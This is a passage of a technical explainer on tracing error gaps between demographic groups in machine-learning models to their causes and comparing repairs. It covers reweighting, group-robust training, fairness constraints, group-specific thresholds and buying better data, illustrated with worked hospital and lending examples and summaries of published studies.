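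Another approach splits a gap into the part that arises because the groups have different features and the part that arises because people with the same features have different outcomes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed this method to compare a model's training population with the population it later serves, but an investigator can apply the same calculation to two groups.

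Like the reweighting by Pfohl and colleagues, the method uses a second model to predict each person's group, but it gives the most weight to people whose group is hard to predict. This produces a shared mix of cases on which to compare the groups.

Suppose 80% of group A's cases are simple and 20% complex, while 40% of group B's are simple and 60% complex. The model errs on 10% of simple cases and 30% of complex cases in A, and on 15% and 40% in B. Total error is 14% in A and 30% in B. The shared mix weights each kind of case by the product of its shares in A and B, divided by the sum of those shares. This gives 0.8 × 0.4/1.2 = 0.267 for simple cases and 0.2 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.15 for complex ones. Scaled to add up to 100%, the weights are 64% for simple cases and 36% for complex ones.

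| Step | Error before | Error after | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change A's mix of cases to the shared mix | 14.0% | 17.2% | 3.2 points |
| Change A's error rates to B's | 17.2% | 24.0% | 6.8 points |
| Change the shared mix to B's mix | 24.0% | 30.0% | 6.0 points |

The difference in the mix of cases accounts for 9.2 points and the difference in error rates for 6.8. This split depends on the mix the investigator chooses for the comparison. If A's cases were reweighted to match B's, each source would account for 8 points, whereas if B's were reweighted to match A's, the mix would account for 10 points and the error rates for 6.

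Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted employment from census data. They trained it in West Virginia without the education feature and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The method correctly attributed much of the drop to differences in employment between people in the two states who had the same features. Adding education and retraining on West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

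Someone who didn't know how the researchers had built this example would have had to consider other explanations. Feng, Singh and colleagues note in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) that different outcomes for cases with the same features may reflect omitted variables, measurement error, different definitions of the outcome, or a real difference in how a feature affects the outcome. The part due to the mix of cases is also ambiguous, as is a gap that disappears after reweighting by age.

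Feng and colleagues also divide each part among individual features. They applied a hospital's model for predicting readmission, trained on patients in general, to patients with heart failure. Accuracy fell from 70% to 53%, mainly because the two groups' features differed. Two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxins and one to mental illness or substance use in remission, contributed most. The hospital's doctors found this plausible because more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. The team still had to find out whether the diagnoses reflected different patients or different record-keeping.

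### Tracing a gap to training examples

Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, estimate how a gap would change if a training example had a different label, feature or group. They calculate how the altered example would change the model's parameters, then how that change would affect the gap. This avoids retraining the model for every example, but it requires the training data and the model's gradients, which describe how its loss responds to small changes in the parameters.

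The calculation assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum, which neural networks usually don't have. Changing someone's group also means generating what the rest of their record would have been, which Yao and Liu do with another neural network. On the COMPAS data, the estimated changes in the gap roughly matched the actual ones. When the researchers altered labels in the Adult data, the method found the altered examples much more reliably than random selection did.

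Outside such an experiment, a high influence score does not show that a label is wrong. Changing a correct "no" to "yes" for a member of the disadvantaged group may also narrow the gap, because it trains the model to favour that group. The scores are most useful for choosing which records an expert should check first.

### A diagnosis from start to finish

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will develop a serious infection. Experts checked the labels in its training data, but the hospital monitors the model using discharge codes, which staff enter for billing. Among 2,000 patients from each group, the model makes 200 errors in group A (an error rate of 0.10) and 300 in group B (0.15). The gap is 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.07, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

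Experts then review all 4,000 cases without seeing the codes. In B, they find 100 infections that the codes left out. The model had missed 80 of these, which the hospital had counted as correct predictions. It had predicted the other 20, which the hospital had counted as errors. B's errors therefore rise by 60 to 360, an error rate of 0.18. The review does not change the number of errors in A, so the gap in error rates grows to 0.08.

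From here on, the hospital has to score the model against the experts' labels, because a repair that caught more of the missed infections would seem to make the model worse if it were scored against the codes. If the training labels had come from the same codes, the hospital would also have to correct those labels before trusting a learning curve.

The hospital next estimates how much four repairs, added one after another, would reduce B's error. For simplicity, A's error stays at 0.10. From a learning curve, the hospital predicts that more examples from B would reduce its error from 0.18 to 0.15. With that much data, a more flexible model would reach 0.13. Patients in a pilot study wear a better sensor alongside the usual one, and using its readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. Adding a new laboratory test lowers it to 0.10, the same as in A.

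The hospital might conclude that scarce data caused 0.03 of the gap, the rigid model 0.02, the sensor 0.02 and the missing feature 0.01. But the shares would be different if it had tested the repairs in another order.

| Order of tests | More data | Flexible model | Better sensor | New feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, model, sensor, feature | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Model, data, feature, sensor | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
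| Average over all orders | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.08 |

Without more examples from B, a flexible model leaves the error at 0.18, because its higher variance cancels the reduction in statistical bias. Once the hospital has the flexible model, more data lowers the error by 0.05. The benefits of the sensor and the laboratory test overlap, because both carry information about the same underlying condition. Whichever comes first lowers the error by 0.02, and the other lowers it by only another 0.01.

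The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses them to divide a change in performance among several changes in the data. Averaging makes the shares independent of the order of the repairs, but the shares don't predict what a single repair would do. For example, the flexible model has a share of 0.01 but would achieve nothing by itself. It's more useful to estimate the error for every combination of repairs the hospital might buy, and four repairs give only 16 combinations.

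The smallest effects are also uncertain. Suppose that, on the 2,000 test patients from B, the laboratory test corrects 40 wrong predictions and makes 20 right ones wrong. The net improvement is 0.01, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.018. A pilot with a few hundred patients could not reliably detect an improvement this small.

### What an outside auditor can test

An auditor who can't retrain a model can still do much of this if the owner provides its predictions for a sample of labelled cases. They can compare error rates, calibration and AUROC between groups, ask experts to relabel cases, compare people with the same score on a second outcome, and pilot a candidate feature. The methods of Cai and colleagues and Feng and colleagues also treat the model as fixed, so they need only its errors on labelled cases and those cases' features.

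Testing better inputs requires permission to run the model on new data, and the test will understate their benefit if the model isn't retrained. In the earlier example of students' test scores, the model had learned from noisy scores to multiply differences from the average by 0.8, and its squared error was 25. Giving the same model perfectly accurate scores would reduce the error to 5, because it would still multiply by 0.8. Retraining it on accurate scores would reduce the error to zero.

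The auditor can't draw the model's learning curve or calculate the influence of its training examples, but can train a separate model on public or newly collected data with the same features. If the new model makes fewer errors for group B than the original does, some of the original's error for that group is reducible. But the comparison won't show whether the original developer had too few examples from B or chose an unsuitable model.

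Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers ("providers") of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess creditworthiness, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Under strict conditions, providers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they need it to detect and correct bias.

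The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers should check which date now applies to their system.

Ceccon and colleagues note that the rules don't specify how a provider should examine its data, and suggest the Data Bias Profile as one way to document the work. A profile could show that a group is scarce in the data or that other features reveal who belongs to it, but not that discharge codes omit some of the group's infections. In the hospital example, it took an expert review to discover that omission.

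## Choosing a repair, and why a new training objective is seldom enough

Once an investigator has found the cause of an error gap, a new training objective is seldom enough to repair it. The objective can use only the information already in the records, and all four common causes of an error gap are defects in those records. Changing how the model trains is still an attractive repair because it needs no new data. Wang and colleagues cite a survey that counted nearly 400 methods for making models fairer, more than half of which alter the training procedure.

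### What training converges to

Take all the patients who have the same recorded features. The model has to give them the same prediction, c. With squared error, their average loss is

average loss = variance of their recorded outcomes + (average recorded outcome − c)²

The variance does not depend on c, so the loss is lowest when c equals the average recorded outcome. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training therefore converges to the expected recorded outcome given the recorded features, E[Y | X]. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is lowest at the same value. Other losses lead to different summaries, such as the median for absolute error, but they all summarise the recorded outcomes of people with the same recorded features.

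A new loss therefore can't restore a missing feature. In the lending example, group B applicants with steady incomes look identical in the data to those with irregular incomes, so they get the same score whatever the loss. A new loss also can't correct a wrong reading. If an oximeter shows 94% both for a patient whose oxygen is 94% and for one whose oxygen is 91%, and their other features match, no objective can separate them. A new loss can't recover the intended target either, because it is calculated from the recorded one. Two hospitals with identical records would get the same model even if cost matched need in one and understated it in the other.

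Reweighting a small group adds no information about it either. In the earlier hospital example, patients in B took 3 days longer to recover than similar patients in A, recovery times had a variance of 100, and A had thousands of patients. Suppose the model can make only one prediction for both groups, and the developer gives B's n patients a share w of the total weight. The prediction is then too low for B by 3(1 − w) days on average, and B's additional squared error is

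(3(1 − w))² + w² × 100/n

| Patients from B | No weight on B | Half of the weight on B | All of the weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.0 | 7.25 | 20.0 |
| 25 | 9.0 | 3.25 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Moderate reweighting helps B because the model had been fitting A. But with only 5 patients from B, putting all the weight on them more than doubles B's additional error, since five people's recovery times are a poor guide to everyone else's. Reweighting also increases A's additional error, which rises from zero to 3.25 with 25 patients from B and half of the weight on them.

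### Why equal errors can require worse predictions

Chen and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that if two groups have different irreducible errors, no model can have the same expected error for both unless it gets new information or has more statistical bias or variance than the best possible model.

The proof takes two lines. The error gap is the difference in irreducible error plus the differences in statistical bias and variance, so if the gap is zero,

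irreducible error of B − irreducible error of A = (bias of A − bias of B) + (variance of A − variance of B)

The left side is not zero, so at least one term on the right isn't zero either. The best possible model has no statistical bias or variance in either group, so a model with equal errors can't be the best possible.

For squared error, bias and variance can't be negative. So if B has higher irreducible error than A, the two groups can have equal error only if A's bias and variance add up to at least the difference. A's predictions would then have to be worse than the best possible.

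The lending example had best achievable errors of 0.10 in group A and 0.40 in group B. Nothing in the data can reduce B's error, so the lender can equalise the errors only by raising A's. If it reverses a random share q of its predictions for A, the wrong ones among them become right and the right ones become wrong:

A's error = 0.10 × (1 − q) + 0.90 × q = 0.10 + 0.80q

This reaches 0.40 when q is 0.375. The model predicted that all 2,000 applicants in A would repay, so the lender has to reverse 750 predictions, including 675 for applicants who would have repaid. This is called levelling down, because errors in A rise from 200 to 800 and nobody in B gets a better prediction.

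Chen and colleagues argue that such a trade is justified only if the model is already close to the best possible one and nobody can measure further variables. Developers tend to skip the second condition. Recording the income pattern lowers B's best achievable error to 0.20, and equalizing the two groups' error rates would then require reversing only 12.5% of A's predictions.

### The best trade-off any model can reach

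The fairness-accuracy frontier is the highest accuracy that any model can reach for each permitted gap. With groups of equal size, the lending example gives these values:

| Largest permitted gap in error | Accuracy, income pattern unrecorded | Accuracy, income pattern recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.10 | 65% | 85% |
| 0 | 60% | 80% |

A training method can choose a point within one column. Collecting the feature moves the lender to the other column, where even a model held to exact equality is more accurate than the unconstrained model was without the feature.

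Wang and colleagues estimated an upper limit on this frontier for real data and compared five existing methods with it on four standard datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. The two most advanced methods came very close to the limit when they started from a nearly optimal model. This is the strongest evidence that such methods work well, and Wang and colleagues conclude that inventing more of them for clean tabular data will bring diminishing returns. They trained and tested on the same full datasets to remove sampling error, so the result does not show how the methods perform when a group has few examples.

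They then randomly deleted 10% of men's feature values and up to 70% of women's in the Adult data, and filled the blanks with each feature's most common value. As they deleted more of the women's values, both the limit and the accuracy of the method they tested fell.

A model trained on limited data also misses the point on the frontier that its developer chose. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* shows that sampling error can raise one group's error and reduce the other's, even when it hardly changes the overall loss.

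### What each method changes

| Method | What it changes | Where it can help |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting and oversampling | How much each example counts | A shared model that mostly fits the majority, or cases missing from the data at a known rate |
| Worst-group training | The weights, during training, in favour of the group with the highest loss | A model that relies on a shortcut that fails in one group |
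| Fairness constraints | Which models training may choose | A poor fit, or some label errors in one direction |
| Separate thresholds | The cut-off for each group | Scores that are too high or low for one group by a known amount |

### Reweighting and oversampling

Oversampling repeats a small group's examples or creates artificial ones. In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024) used SMOTE, which generates artificial patients by interpolating between similar real ones. They balanced men and women in two heart disease datasets and compared the false negative rates.

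| Dataset | Women, original data | Women, balanced data | Men, original data | Men, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 36% | 85% | 28% | 67% |
| Coronary artery disease | 25% | 5% | 13% | 12% |

In the heart failure data, balancing made the model much worse for both sexes and widened the gap. The dataset had only 299 patients, including only 34 women who had died, so there was little to interpolate from. In the coronary data, which had more than twice as many patients, balancing helped women so much that the gap reversed. Training on only the women in that data also gave them a very low false negative rate, which suggests that fitting men had made the original model fit women worse. Straw and colleagues point out that artificial patients made from the existing data only change what the model gives weight to.

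Reweighting is better justified when the investigator knows how cases went missing. If half of B's positive cases never entered the data, counting each remaining one twice restores the right proportions.

### Worst-group training

The best-known version, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), raises the weight of groups with a higher loss after each batch of examples. This works if training can reduce the worst-off group's loss. If that group's outcomes are harder to predict, its weight keeps rising without reducing its loss, and other groups that share the model may lose accuracy.

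Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested five forms of Group DRO, balanced sampling, separate models for each group, and choosing among models by their worst group's performance. They used the records of about 264,000 hospital patients to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions. With few exceptions, none of these methods beat standard training for any group defined by age, sex or race. In predictions of death at one hospital, a group's loss mostly followed its death rate, so a high loss was not a reliable sign of a badly served group. Optimising for the worst-off age group reduced accuracy, especially for younger patients.

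Balanced sampling roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients in the model of hospital deaths. Pfohl and colleagues note that they mainly tested flexible models on large datasets, and that the methods might help more with simpler models or smaller samples. To improve predictions for a particular group, they recommend collecting more examples from it or adding features that reduce noise.

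*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar result after comparing methods on two large collections of X-rays. None did better for the worst-off group than balancing the groups in the training data. Balancing sometimes beat standard training.

Worst-group training has done much better on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists worst-group accuracy there as 43.4% with standard training and 88.9% with Group DRO, although the two figures come from different papers. The usual task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men, so a model can keep its average loss low by treating a male face as a sign of dark hair. The hair is visible in every photograph, so the objective only has to make the model use it. This probably explains why worst-group training helps so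 much on such benchmarks and so little with hospital records, where the necessary information may be absent.

Recent studies are mixed in the same way:

- *CIFA* (2026), which tested programs that analyse faces, raised accuracy for the worst-off group in one collection from 65.9% to 74.2% by weighting groups. The best method varied with the dataset and the network.
- Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, added a penalty that stops Group DRO from putting nearly all the weight on one group. For women with squamous lung cancer, the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, was 17.4 points higher than with an ordinary reweighted loss.
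- *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that carefully tuned standard training often matched or beat specialised methods across seven datasets. Randomly altering the training images, a common way to improve accuracy, also improved fairness on several of them.
- *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies on chest X-rays and found no significant difference in how much AUROC varied between groups.

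These methods are worth trying because they need little beyond computing time. They should be compared with both a well-tuned standard model and a balanced one, since a weak baseline makes any new objective look good.

### Fairness constraints

Constrained training looks for the most accurate model whose error gap stays below a set limit. Many methods instead add a penalty to the loss that grows with the gap. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict each person's group from the model's scores or internal calculations, and the model's loss increases when those predictions are correct.

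Zhang and colleagues gradually increased the penalty in three such methods. With a large enough penalty, the gaps in sensitivity and specificity between ethnic groups closed. But AUROC fell substantially, calibration worsened, and no group did better on any measure without losing on another. This is levelling down in a real model, and it is worse than in the lending example, where B's position did not change.

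*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found even less benefit in software that predicts whether students will answer their next question correctly. Neither reweighting nor adversarial training significantly reduced the difference between groups in any of the networks tested. One network came close to zero difference but lost 13 points of AUROC. The networks' internal calculations already carried little information about group membership, so the adversary had almost nothing to remove. The paper suggests the difference came from labels and coverage that varied between groups.

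Studies that judge success only by equality between groups tend to report better results. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) reports that reweighting, a constraint and adjusted thresholds each improved both fairness measures for patients treated for opioid addiction. Such measures can improve without anyone getting a more accurate prediction, so an investigator should report each group's error before and after a repair, as well as the gap between groups.

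#### When a constraint undoes a label error

A constraint can also make a model more accurate. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove this for certain label errors and a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires the same true positive rate in both groups.

Suppose group A supplies 75% of the data and group B 25%. In each group, the best possible classifier marks half of the people as ill, and a random 20% of its answers are wrong. Doctors miss a random 40% of the ill patients in B and record them as healthy. Among the people in B whom the best classifier marks as ill, 80% are ill, but only 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% have a recorded diagnosis. Because this is less than half, a classifier trained in the standard way marks everyone in B as healthy.

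The constraint rules this out because a model that finds no ill patients in B would also have to find none in A, which would cause far more errors. The best classifier finds 80% of the recorded patients in both groups, since random misses don't change that share, so it satisfies the constraint even on the faulty labels.

| | Standard training | Training with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Members of B marked as ill | 0% | 50% |
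| Overall error against the recorded labels | 22.5% | 23.0% |
| Overall error against the true labels | 27.5% | 20.0% |

For label errors of this kind, Blum and Stangl prove that the constraint recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r((1 − e)(1 − 2m) − e) > 0

where r is B's share of the data, e is the best classifier's error rate and m is the share of B's ill patients that doctors miss. Here the left side is 0.44. If B makes up at most a quarter of the data and e is below one third, the condition holds however many patients the doctors miss, as long as they don't miss them all. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show that the original conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and extend the result to errors that vary with a person's features up to a limit.

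Equalised odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, fails in this example because ill patients in B whom the doctors missed count as false positives when the model correctly classifies them as ill. The best classifier therefore seems to violate the constraint.

The theorem also assumes that the illness is equally common in both groups and that doctors miss patients at random. Suppose instead that half of the ill patients in each group have mild symptoms, which the features reveal, and that doctors diagnose every ill patient in A but only the severe cases in B. A model that predicts these diagnoses perfectly finds every recorded patient in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity, but it misses half of B's ill patients. The constraint doesn't prevent this because it relies on the faulty labels, and here the model can learn which patients doctors miss.

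Osei (2026) measured a related failure in *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*. A program divided a budget between people so that two groups had the same average predicted benefit. In a minimal case, each group has one person, whose predicted benefit from the whole budget is 10, so each person gets half of the budget and a predicted benefit of 5. If the second person's true benefit from the whole budget is 8, they get only 4 from their half, and the predictions don't show this inequality.

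Osei tested this on US census data with a model that predicted income. Enforcing equality on the predictions removed 66% of the disparity in true income in California and 64% in Texas. Someone who saw only the predictions would have thought that the constraint had removed all of it. In simulations with random prediction errors, increasing the population from 500 to 8,000 people made the remaining disparity less variable but no smaller.

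### Separate thresholds

Setting a separate threshold for each group changes who counts as positive but leaves the scores unchanged. Sharma and Deshpande show that this is effectively what equal opportunity does in the missed diagnoses example. Each recorded probability in B is 0.6 times the true one, so true risks of 80% and 20% become scores of 48% and 12%. A threshold of 30% for B, instead of 50%, separates them correctly. The scores are still too low, which matters if a doctor reads them as risks.

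The same repair works for the clinic that used cost to measure need. Costs in B were 25% lower at the same need, so a cut-off of 6 for B would select patients with the same need as a cut-off of 8 for A. But to set that cut-off, the clinic has to know the 25% figure, which it can learn only from a better measure of need.

Adjusting thresholds to equalise error rates does harm when the rates differ only because risk is distributed differently in each group. In the earlier example with two risk levels, a perfectly calibrated model had a false positive rate of 11% in A and 43% in B. To lower B's rate to 11%, the clinic would have to mark only a random 26% of the people in B with a 60% risk. It would then miss 79% of B's ill patients instead of 18%. Chen and colleagues regard such randomised corrections as unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is. *On the Societal Impact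 of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

Law may also limit the choice of repair. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* notes that lawyers commonly read the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as prohibiting different predictive models for different groups.

### Comparing purchases

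The other repairs cost money, and an investigator can compare them by the expected fall in error per dollar. The hospital in the previous section had four options for reducing group B's error of 0.18. The table adds an invented cost for each option over the model's expected life.

| Purchase | Cost | Fall in B's error | Fall per $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More examples from B | $60,000 | 0.03 | 0.0050 |
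| Flexible model | $20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| More examples and flexible model | $80,000 | 0.05 | 0.0063 |
| Laboratory test | $40,000 | 0.02 | 0.0050 |
| Better sensor | $100,000 | 0.02 | 0.0020 |
| Better sensor, after the laboratory test | $100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0010 |

Once the hospital has more examples, the flexible model is the best purchase, since it lowers the error by another 0.02 for $20,000. With $120,000, the hospital should buy the examples, the model and the laboratory test, which together would lower B's error to 0.11. The hospital should count costs over the whole period of use, because it pays for examples once but pays for a test or sensor with every new patient.

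Checking the labels still comes before other repairs. Zhang and colleagues asked a radiologist to check 1,200 X-ray reports that software had labelled "no finding", and the label was correct for only 64% of them. Its accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients aged 80 or over. The classifiers also performed much worse for older patients. Adding more X-rays of older patients, labelled by the same software, would mostly have added more of the same errors. A better target can also do more than any of the methods above. In a test by the manufacturer of the health-cost score, changing the target cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84%.

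#### Sampling in batches

A developer who decides to buy examples can use adaptive sampling instead of fixing the number for each group in advance. The developer buys a small batch, updates each group's learning curve, and buys the next batch from the group whose error is falling fastest. In the earlier learning-curve example, group A had 10,000 examples and B had 400, with the same error. Another 100 examples would reduce B's error by 0.0053 and A's by only 0.00005. Even if B were 10% of the population and the developer cared only about average error, the batch from B would reduce that error about 12 times as much as the batch from A.

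The rule for buying examples has to depend on how fast each group's error falls as examples are added. In the lending example, if the lender always bought examples from the group with the highest error, it would spend its whole budget on group B, where the error stays at 0.40 however many applicants it records.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* shows how to divide a fixed budget for collecting examples between two groups served by one linear model. If features relate to the outcome similarly in both groups, the developer should take more examples from the group that has more varied features and matters more to the objective. If those relationships differ greatly and the developer doesn't already know how each group's features are distributed, the two sample sizes should be closer to equal. This second result applies to a lender that must learn both the distributions and the relationships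 from the same sample, but not to one that has feature data on all its applicants and repayment records for only a few.

#### Collecting a feature only where it matters

It can be enough to collect a new feature for only some people. Suppose a laboratory test can change a patient's estimated risk by at most 20 percentage points, and the hospital treats everyone whose estimated risk is above 50%. The test can change the decision only for patients whose estimated risk is between 30% and 70%. If 15% of patients fall in that range, testing only them leads to the same decisions as testing everyone, at 15% of the cost.

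The other patients' results are then missing at random, though the model still needs a flag marking them as missing. Selecting patients by score is also easier to defend than testing everyone in one group, which would put the whole burden of extra testing on the people for whom the model already works badly.

#### Testing the repair

The final test should use new cases with better labels than those in the training data. In the missed diagnoses example, the standard model does half a percentage point better than the constrained model when tested against the recorded labels, but 7.5 points worse when tested against the true labels. A hospital that compared the two models on its ordinary records would therefore choose the worse one.

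Such a test may require experts to re-examine few patients, because only the cases on which the two models disagree affect the comparison. In this example, they disagree about half of group B, or one patient in eight. If experts re-examined 100 of those patients, they would find about 80 ill, with a margin of error of about 8 points, whereas only about 48 would be ill according to the recorded labels.
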